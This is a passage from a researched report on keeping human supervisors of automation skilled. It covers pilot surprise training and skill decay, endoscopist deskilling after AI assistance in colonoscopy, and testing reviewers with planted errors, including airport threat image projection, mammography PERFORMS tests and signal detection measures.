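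A startled person needs something simple to do until the reflex passes. Flight Safety Foundation describes callouts that pilots can learn in a briefing and an hour of simulator practice. Pilots bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyse the problem and decide what to do. In *Startle Effect Management*, written for the European aviation regulator, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) developed another simple technique for pilots to use after a startle or surprise, along with a training session. The FAA similarly advises crews to respond to an unexpected turn by regaining control first and investigating afterwards.

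A surprised person has to work out what is happening, which trainees cannot practise if the instructor has already told them. They also cannot practise under time pressure if they set the pace themselves. In a simulator experiment, two groups of 20 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which a wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. One group brought on the stall themselves and felt it develop, while the other started in a paused stall and had to recover as soon as the simulator restarted. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had set their own pace felt more time pressure and lowered the nose less forcefully. They also seemed somewhat better at recognising a stall, though this difference could be due to chance.

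Regulations require fairly standard scenarios for pilots' checks, and airlines can make the training for those checks just as predictable. Pilots who know that an engine will fail during take-off can practise the procedure and complete it in time. But they get no practice in noticing that something is wrong or working out what it is, and the failure is unlikely to startle them.

Standard scenarios let examiners give every pilot the same test and apply the same criteria, which is an important advantage. Evidence-based training, the competency scheme mentioned earlier, gives up some of this uniformity. Another solution would be to keep the same standard but vary the circumstances. For example, nuclear examiners could still require an operator to start a pump before pressure fell below an agreed limit, but the leak could begin at any point in the shift and show first on a different gauge each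 time.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar circumstances

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in circumstances they had not practised.

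These pilots knew the procedures but had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven argues that people must learn this recognition as a skill, by facing an emergency in its many forms. The experiment did not test whether more varied training would improve recognition.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested this directly in a study published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 17 years' experience, flew a simulated twin-engine light aircraft. All the pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures over 14 runs, which took about half an hour. The instructors told ten of them exactly what would fail and had them repeat one kind of problem before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed up this group's problems, varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the failure occurred, and explained each problem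 only after the pilots had tried it once.

The pilots then took off from a different airport for a surprise test. The right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. When an aircraft in this condition flies too slowly, high power in the good engine rolls it over and the controls cannot stop it. To land safely, the pilot has to keep the speed up or use little power. None of the pilots had practised such a landing.

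Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed somewhere else and four lost control. Three pilots in this group added power as the aircraft began to roll, which made the roll worse. The difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups were small and the assignment was not completely random, because the researchers moved a few pilots to balance experience.

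The varied group was slower to identify some of the failures during practice, but most pilots in the predictable group failed the later test. An instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the practice sessions went would probably have chosen the predictable one.

Another test in the same experiment was closer to supervising a machine. The airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the indicated speed with the aircraft's angle, rate of climb and ground speed. Those who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Varied practice with engines and rudders therefore gave no clear advantage in spotting a false reading. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the Berlin finding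 that experience with one kind of failure does little to prepare people for another.

### From the simulator to real events

Researchers have sometimes tested simulator training in flight. In work funded by the FAA, pilots used inexpensive desktop simulators to learn how to recover an aircraft that had rolled or pitched into a dangerous position. The researchers then put them in similar positions in an aerobatic aeroplane. The results suggested that they recovered somewhat better than pilots who had received no such training. This is good evidence that the skills can carry over to flight, but the pilots had volunteered for an experiment in an aerobatic aeroplane, so they had reason to expect something unusual.

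Trainees' expectation of a failure is harder to remove from a simulator than physical differences. They know that they are safe and that the instructor has probably planned a failure. Driskell and Johnston do not think training needs to reproduce mortal danger, because a good simulation can be absorbing under moderate stress and extreme stress can stop people from learning. This applies better to pressure than to surprise, because an instructor can create genuine time pressure with a falling gauge but cannot recreate the disbelief of an operator whose machine has worked for ten years. The instructor can get closer by running some sessions with no failure and, in others, placing the failure late in an otherwise ordinary shift.

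Events may also become less like those in training. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, note that modern aircraft can be in too many different states for anyone to write a procedure for each. They expect emergencies to become rarer and less alike as automation improves, so pilots will need to adapt to problems they weren't trained for. The review also identifies a gap in how researchers measure this ability, so a regulator that wanted to require it would have trouble designing a test.

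It is also unclear how long the gains last. The Dutch pilots were tested shortly after practising, but a captain may wait six months between sessions. Low and colleagues call for tests some time after training and in real competition. Testing under real conditions is easier in sport, where there are contests every week, than in a reactor control room, where an operator may never face the emergency he trained for.

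## Keeping the skill to take over

Bainbridge warned that a supervisor who only watches a machine loses the skill he needs to take over from it. The supervisor may also become worse at judging the machine while it runs, to a degree that depends on the kind of error. Rejecting a wrong recommendation sometimes takes only part of the skill. The driver who knew that her route ran north could reject the navigation device's directions without being able to plan the route herself. But to avoid an omission error, the supervisor often has to do the machine's work himself, as when a doctor has to find a growth that the software failed to mark.

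Skill decay affects people who could once do the task. Newcomers who have always worked with the machine may never have learned to do the task without it, in which case a refresher session can't restore the skill. To show decay, researchers have to test people before and after a period without practice, but to show that people failed to learn, they have to compare learners who had the machine with learners who didn't.

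### What airline pilots had kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

One part of the experiment tested how well the pilots read the instruments and moved the controls. They flew some stretches by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and others by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all off, yet the pilots strayed off course in only one of 96 hand-flown course assignments during arrival. They had more trouble with speed, particularly after abandoning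 a landing, when they were more than 10 knots off in 14 of 64 assignments. The researchers judged these skills rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All of them had learned this method, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they struggled when they had to keep consulting the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven pilots misjudged the charted point for abandoning the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

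The researchers also introduced false altitude, heading and airspeed readings after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots about them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong and said so. But about a third did not visibly compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with working ones elsewhere in the cockpit, and 12 of the 16 followed the altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least four times.

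Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling readings in recurrent training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures. That explanation fits the later Dutch experiment on predictable training.

The pilots took these tests only once, and nobody had measured how well they navigated earlier in their careers. The experiment shows that their thinking skills were weak, but we can only infer from the training they remembered that these skills had declined. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that measured such a decline directly. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots retained their hand skills well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal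 situations.

Watching the automation closely might provide some of the missing practice. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps following what the computer is doing helps pilots keep their navigation skills. But people who concentrate poorly may also do worse on any test, and a sample of 16 pilots is too small to tell which explanation is right.

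### Flying by hand with passengers aboard

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, according to the FAA's circular on flight path management. The FAA warns that an airline that insists too strongly on automation may erode its pilots' skills. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially a whole flight.

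The FAA wants pilots to practise with different combinations of automation switched off. With the autopilot off and the flight director on, the pilot moves the controls but the computer still works out where to steer. With the flight director off too, the pilot has to work this out from the instruments, and if the autothrottle is off, the pilot also controls the engines. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study at least sometimes practised with the flight director on. The researchers thought this kind of practice was probably not enough to keep the pilots' instrument scanning sharp.

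The FAA's example combinations involve only these three systems. Casner's pilots struggled most without the flight management computer, so an airline could work through every example and still leave its pilots' weakest skill unpractised. The circular says that manual flying can include working without the computer or the moving map, but an airline would have to plan for this separately.

Flying by hand for practice on a passenger flight adds to the crew's workload and takes away some of their automated help. The FAA leaves the decision to the captain, who should consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, the condition of the aircraft, and the crew's experience and state of mind. It advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A quota might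 lead a tired crew to switch off the autopilot in busy airspace to meet it before the month ends.

Leaving the decision to captains also has a drawback, because the captains who most need to practice flying by hand have the most reason to leave the autopilot on. On very long flights, extra pilots share the work and some get little time at the controls, so the FAA asks airlines to give them regular opportunities to fly.

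Pilots can practise most safely on a clear day in light traffic, but those conditions are not much like an emergency. Simulators can supply harder ones. One exercise the FAA suggests is flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control. The FAA says that starting at the final stretch to the runway would test little beyond basic physical control of the aircraft, a skill that Casner's pilots had mostly kept.

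### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this measure at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

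Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

The study was observational and used existing records. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier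 endoscopists may have worked faster. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether endoscopists had sped up.

They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. They also acknowledge that the large falls at the centres with the highest starting rates could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

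In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, still below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may look useful in trials partly because it has made doctors worse at working without it. But both later rates could also have fallen because the patients had fewer adenomas or the examinations were more hurried. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

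If the endoscopists did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they had decades of experience and still did hundreds of examinations without AI in the second period. The researchers suggest that relying on AI may have made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the remedy might be to restore the habit of searching, since the doctors would still have the skill. An earlier laboratory study the researchers cite offers some support, as it found that people's eyes moved less when AI was helping them look for polyps, the growths that include adenomas.

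### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

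Six of the doctors were experienced, and their detection rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was significant. The trial's margin of error allows for a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding a polyp, which is smaller than the 31% fall estimated in Poland. However, the Polish estimate has a wide margin too, so both results could be consistent with a modest decline.

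The studies also tested somewhat different things. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, so a doctor who relied on its markers one day might still partly expect them the next. The Norwegians lost the AI altogether, so they had time to drop the habit. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor might be especially likely to miss. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

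A much longer Japanese study followed 53 endoscopists for three years, during which some examinations used AI and some did not, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, but three years of AI use evidently did not cause a general decline.

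*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, questions whether the adenoma detection rate is the right measure. In the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while the doctor became worse at finding dangerous growths.

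In a December 2025 reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. The later results make a large, general loss of skill less likely but do not rule out a smaller loss or a temporary lapse in attention.

### Programmers who learned with an AI

All these endoscopists had some experience before they used AI, though some of the Norwegians had done only 100 colonoscopies. The seven less experienced Norwegians found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after they took the AI away. The rate without AI was then 36.3%, but the apparent gain over the original rate disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination, so the doctors' own skill had not measurably improved.

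Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a software library new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 50%, against 67% for those who had worked without it. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that someone reviewing an AI's code would need most. These results give some support to Mitchell and colleagues' warning about people who learn a job with an AI agent.

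Some participants who used AI learned well. Those who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz also came immediately after a short exercise, so it cannot show whether months of work with AI would widen or close the gap.

This is a reason for training programmes to have newcomers do the task themselves before they supervise a machine doing it, as nuclear trainees already do.

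### Practice without the AI

Several doctors have proposed a medical equivalent of hand-flying. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that looked only at the combined result might not notice a decline in doctors' unaided performance until the AI failed.

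Van de Sande and colleagues argue that if a machine reliably takes over part of a task, people can sensibly practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They consider the resulting loss of skill unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the machine is unavailable or misleading. A hospital therefore has to decide which abilities those are before it schedules any practice.

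Switching off the AI for practice may also be unfair to patients, and hand-flying with passengers aboard raises a similar concern. If AI helps doctors find more cancers, patients examined without it may get worse care. Simulation avoids this problem, as it does in aviation, if the images are realistic enough to exercise the same skill.

Lung specialists seem to favour practice without AI. For *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026), Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as the bronchoscope. Of these, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, 86% considered simulation important for maintaining competence, and 70% supported measures such as requiring a minimum number of procedures without AI. More worried that trainees would fail to develop skills (83%) than that routine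 AI use would erode existing ones (73%).

The survey measured opinions and did not test anyone's skill. The researchers invited participants through professional networks. AI is still uncommon in much of this specialty, so many respondents were predicting a problem they had not experienced. Their answers suggest that AI-free sessions would meet little resistance, but not that the sessions would work.

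### How often to practise

A practice schedule needs a minimum standard of performance and a measured rate of decay. Together they determine the longest safe interval between sessions.

Suppose newly trained supervisors catch 95% of one kind of failure in the simulator, and without practice the figure falls by three percentage points a month. If the job requires at least 80%, they need to practise at least every (95 − 80) ÷ 3 = 5 months. Another skill that starts at the same level but fades by only one point a month would need practice every 15 months, so an annual session would be enough for that skill but would come seven months too late for the first.

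These figures are invented, and real forgetting may not follow a straight line. The five months in the example is also an average. Many supervisors would reach the limit sooner, so the interval has to suit people who forget quickly. Thorough initial training can lengthen the interval, as the soldiers' extra practice with the machine gun suggests.

The minimum standard should be based on what the job requires. Nuclear examiners can base theirs on the pressure at which a delay in starting a pump becomes dangerous. A hospital would have to decide how many missed growths it could accept from a doctor working without AI, which is harder because even good doctors miss some.

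To measure how quickly skills fade, researchers could train a large group to the same level, then test some members after one month without practice and others after three, six or 12. Each person should take only one of these later tests, because taking a test is also practice. The tests should measure hand skills and thinking skills separately, since evidence from pilots suggests they fade at different speeds.

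Few such measurements exist for people who supervise machines. The 1971 experiment tested pilots after a single gap of four months, so it shows that some skills had faded by then but not when they fell below a safe level. Casner and colleagues tested pilots only once, so their results give no rate. The colonoscopy studies do not give one either, because the doctors continued to examine patients. The rate is unknown for people who review AI-written code, and any measurement may soon be out of date because the tools change often.

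Airlines and nuclear plants already test people at fixed intervals and could use those tests to estimate the missing rates of skill loss. They would need to record when each person last practised the skill and test it before the refresher session. Otherwise, a captain who practises an approach without the flight computer just before the test may pass because he has relearned the skill, even if he had lost it since his last session.

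## Testing supervisors with planted errors

An airline can use a simulator to find out whether a captain still has a skill, but it learns much less from his ordinary flights because the automation so rarely goes wrong. Ordinary work reveals just as little about most other supervisors. Suppose an insurance analyst reviews 200 AI decisions on claims every shift, two of which are wrong. If she approved all 200 without reading them, she would still be right 99% of the time. Her employer might never learn of the two errors, because nobody checks the decisions she approves.

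Doctors and radiographers who read mammograms, or breast X-rays, have a similar problem. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When British readers recall a woman for further tests, the results soon show whether they were right. If they don't recall her, they may hear nothing until her next screening three years later, unless a cancer appears sooner. They therefore get prompt feedback on false alarms but very little on misses.

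Employers can test supervisors by planting errors: inserting known wrong outputs or test cases into training or live work and recording whether the supervisor catches them. Failures in initial training are meant to give people experience, but planted errors can also measure how well they do the job. Airports and the British breast-screening service have used the method for years.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

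Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which they almost never find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that merges an X-ray image of a threat item from a library with the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes and evaluates TIP.

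The EU's detailed aviation security rules, as adopted in 2015, require each screener to log in with a unique identifier. When the software adds a fictional threat, such as a gun, to the image of a suitcase, it must give the screener no hint that it has done so. If she reports the threat, she sees a message that it was fictional. If she lets the suitcase through, she sees a message that she missed the threat. In both cases she sees the image again. If she reports a threat when the software has added nothing, she sees a message saying so and knows to treat the suitcase as a real case. The system must keep her results for at least 12 months.

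Many countries require TIP. The EU rules allow it as one of two forms of recurrent training. Screeners can do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, or they can train on the job with TIP. Only screeners who spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment can choose TIP, and the TIP library must have at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. All X-ray screeners must also recertify at least every three years by passing a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Those who don't pass both within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose their authorisation.

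At many airports, screeners whose Threat Image Projection (TIP) results fall below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. This is a more direct check on everyday performance than most supervisors face.

It is less clear how much TIP improves detection. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that frequent feedback should help, partly by motivating screeners. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted items, but this figure doesn't show how many they would have caught without TIP or how many real weapons they would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners elsewhere. The two figures come from different places and kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat a high TIP score as proof of security.

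Unrealistic images may inflate the score. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from the airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray and 8% when it had placed the item in a bag. The screeners had spent an hour learning what flaws to look for, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. Even so, screeners could learn to look for projection flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores but make security worse.

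### Sixty difficult mammograms

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), the British scheme for mammogram readers, tests them outside their live work. *Guidance for breast screening mammographers* makes it compulsory for everyone who reads the images. Readers receive a set of 60 cases twice a year.

PERFORMS explains how the organisers build a set of cases. Screening centres send in difficult cases from real patients, and the organisers remove identifying details. Expert radiologists then judge how hard each case is and whether it suits the scheme. Participants read the cases and record their decisions, and the software immediately shows them how far they agreed with the experts. The cases are deliberately hard, so the organisers discourage trainees from taking part.

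The test is only one of the checks on a reader. Under England's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, each reader should report at least 5,000 cases a year and have their PERFORMS results compared annually with their results in real screening. Two people must read every mammogram. A reader with poor figures may be retrained, for example at an accredited training centre.

Two studies provide reasonable evidence that PERFORMS measures real screening skill. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) found that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 more experienced readers detected 86%. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their actual screening results. Readers who found many cancers at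 work scored higher on PERFORMS than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

The evidence that the test improves readers' performance is weaker. In October 2021 the organisers offered an optional set designed to teach readers which features do not need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. This is encouraging, but the change may not carry over to the clinic, and the cases in the two ordinary tests may have differed.

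### Why rejecting everything is no solution

A planted-error test that counted only the errors caught would be easy to game. The insurance analyst could catch both planted errors by rejecting all 200 decisions, 198 of which are correct.

Signal detection theory measures a supervisor's performance with two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects. Together, these rates give her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her response bias, which is her general leaning towards accepting or rejecting.

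The usual formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A positive c means the person leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them.

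Suppose three analysts each review 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct decisions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Carl | 99 of 100 | 891 of 900 | 0 | −2.33 |

Carl has the highest hit rate, but he is useless as a supervisor because he rejects 99% of all decisions and cannot tell wrong ones from correct ones. Ben catches more errors than Ana because he rejects decisions more readily, not because he is better at recognizing errors.

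Whether the company should prefer Ana or Ben depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On shifts with 200 decisions and two errors, Ben would catch about one more error than Ana every five shifts, but he would also reject about 100 more correct decisions. Catching the extra error might be worth those rejections if missing it could kill somebody, but probably not if missing it costs the company £50.

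English breast screening makes a similar comparison with a chart that plots each reader's cancer detection rate against the rate at which he recalls women. A reader who finds more cancers than average and recalls fewer women needs to do nothing. One who finds more cancers but also recalls more women should review the healthy women he recalled. (Doctors use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, so a sensitive reader in a medical report may only be a cautious one.)

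At airports, too, a minimum hit rate on its own gives screeners a reason to flag more bags. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes TIP reports that also list how often each screener raised an alarm when the software had planted nothing, which would expose someone like Carl.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the insurance company sends its analyst on a course and wants to know whether it worked. She caught 50% of errors before the course, and the company hopes that she will catch 80% afterwards. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an improvement or decline that is only chance (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of errors it needs in each period:

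n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. With catch rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.09, or about 36. The company needs to plant about 36 errors before the course and 36 after it.

Testing an analyst on 36 errors before the course and 36 after takes 18 shifts each time at the natural rate of two errors a shift. If the company plants ten more errors in each shift, the analyst meets 12 a shift and each test takes three shifts.

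Planting errors also reduces rechecking. To count natural errors, somebody has to find the ones the analyst missed, which means rechecking all 3,600 decisions from 18 shifts, twice over. If the company counts only planted errors, it needs four shifts each time. It already knows where those errors are, so it only has to recheck the decisions she rejected, to see how many were correct.

Detecting smaller improvements takes far more errors. To tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%, the company would need about 290 errors in each period, which would take roughly 25 shifts even with planting. If an employer plants five errors a year and an analyst goes from catching three to catching four, the employer has learned almost nothing about whether she has improved.

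### The prevalence effect

Planting ten errors raises the share of wrong decisions in the analyst's work from 1% to about 6%, and the higher rate alone may make her better at catching them. People miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

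Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session.

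The PERFORMS test sets contain far more cancers than a normal day's work, so they test how well readers do when they expect to find cancer. A reader could do well on them and still miss cancers in the clinic.

Much of the effect is a change in response bias. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that as targets become rarer, people become less willing to report one, so their hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, so being more willing to report a target would not recover everything they miss.

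Planted cases can counteract people's tendency to miss rare events. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people classified images of white blood cells in contests for small prizes. A third of the images were test cases with feedback. In the rest, the share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test cases from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

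The company should plant errors at the same rate before and after the course. If it planted them only afterwards, the analyst might improve even if the course had taught her nothing. It should also expect her to catch fewer errors once planting stops. Airports avoid this drop by running TIP all the time. The company could instead plant errors slowly enough that they stay rare, as Evans and colleagues did, but testing one person would then take months.

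If the aim is to catch more errors rather than to measure people, a second reviewer is an alternative to planting errors. An experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every case. But a second reviewer helps only if there is a good rule for combining the answers. In an earlier study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells on average when 10% of the cells were cancerous. A majority vote among seven of them did even worse, because most voters were making the same mistake. Some English screening services send a case to a third person whenever two reviewers disagree, so a problem that only one reviewer notices gets another look.

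### Planting the mistakes an AI would make

Screeners and mammogram readers mostly search for rare objects. Somebody who supervises an AI also has to reject plausible but wrong answers, so the planted errors must be wrong AI outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study that planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the message contained something false or left something out.

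People writing test cases easily forget to include omissions, which can be the hardest errors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers rather than people. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were passages that Litvak had deleted. An employer should also measure false alarms, which Litvak's test did not. Nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers. An employer can make its errors more realistic by collecting the AI's own past mistakes, much as PERFORMS collects difficult cases from screening centres.

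The company must also decide whether it is testing the person alone or the person and the machine together. The EU's 2015 rules allow airports to use software that clears simple X-ray images without showing them to a screener, but the software may not clear images with planted items. Every planted gun therefore reaches a screener, but the software might wrongly clear a real one, so the screeners' hit rate could stay at 88% while the airport let more weapons through.

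This matters more as the software does more of the work. Bielby (2026) reports that the European Civil Aviation Conference has certified an AI system that lets operators skip routine images and look only at flagged bags. Planting items in flagged bags would test whether operators take the alarms seriously, but an airport would need a separate test for weapons that the AI fails to flag.

### Risks to live work and to trust

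A planted error in live work can do real damage if the supervisor misses it. A fictional gun in an X-ray image is harmless, but a planted refusal of a valid insurance claim could reach the customer. The company would have to hold back every planted decision after the analyst had dealt with it, and make someone responsible for ensuring that none reached a customer. The EU rules require an administrator for each TIP system, restrict access to its controls, and forbid it from interfering with the normal working of the X-ray equipment.

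Tests that go beyond an image on a screen carry more risk. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026) requires national authorities to test airport security by simulating attempted attacks, and to write a protocol that takes account of legal, safety and operational requirements. A hospital would need a similar protocol before it planted a false diagnosis in a real patient's record, though an invented patient or a separate test set would usually be safer.

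Planting errors also takes time away from real cases. Ten extra decisions add 5% to the analyst's workload, and if they make her more willing to reject, her colleagues will have to deal with more false alarms.

Staff may resent being tested without notice, especially if the results can cost them their jobs. Readers know when they are taking the PERFORMS test, which avoids the surprise but means the test cannot show how they behave in routine work. A fair compromise for live work is to tell staff that some errors are planted and what the results are for, but not which errors or when. Immediate feedback should help too, because it gives staff something useful in return for being watched. It also eases Bainbridge's worry about trust, because a supervisor who learns at once that an error was planted has no reason to blame the machine for it.

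The greater danger is that people stop taking real errors seriously. A screener who has seen hundreds of fictional guns may assume that the next one is fictional too. She should therefore have to treat every gun as real until the message appears.

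## Doctors and AI: the courses and whether they work

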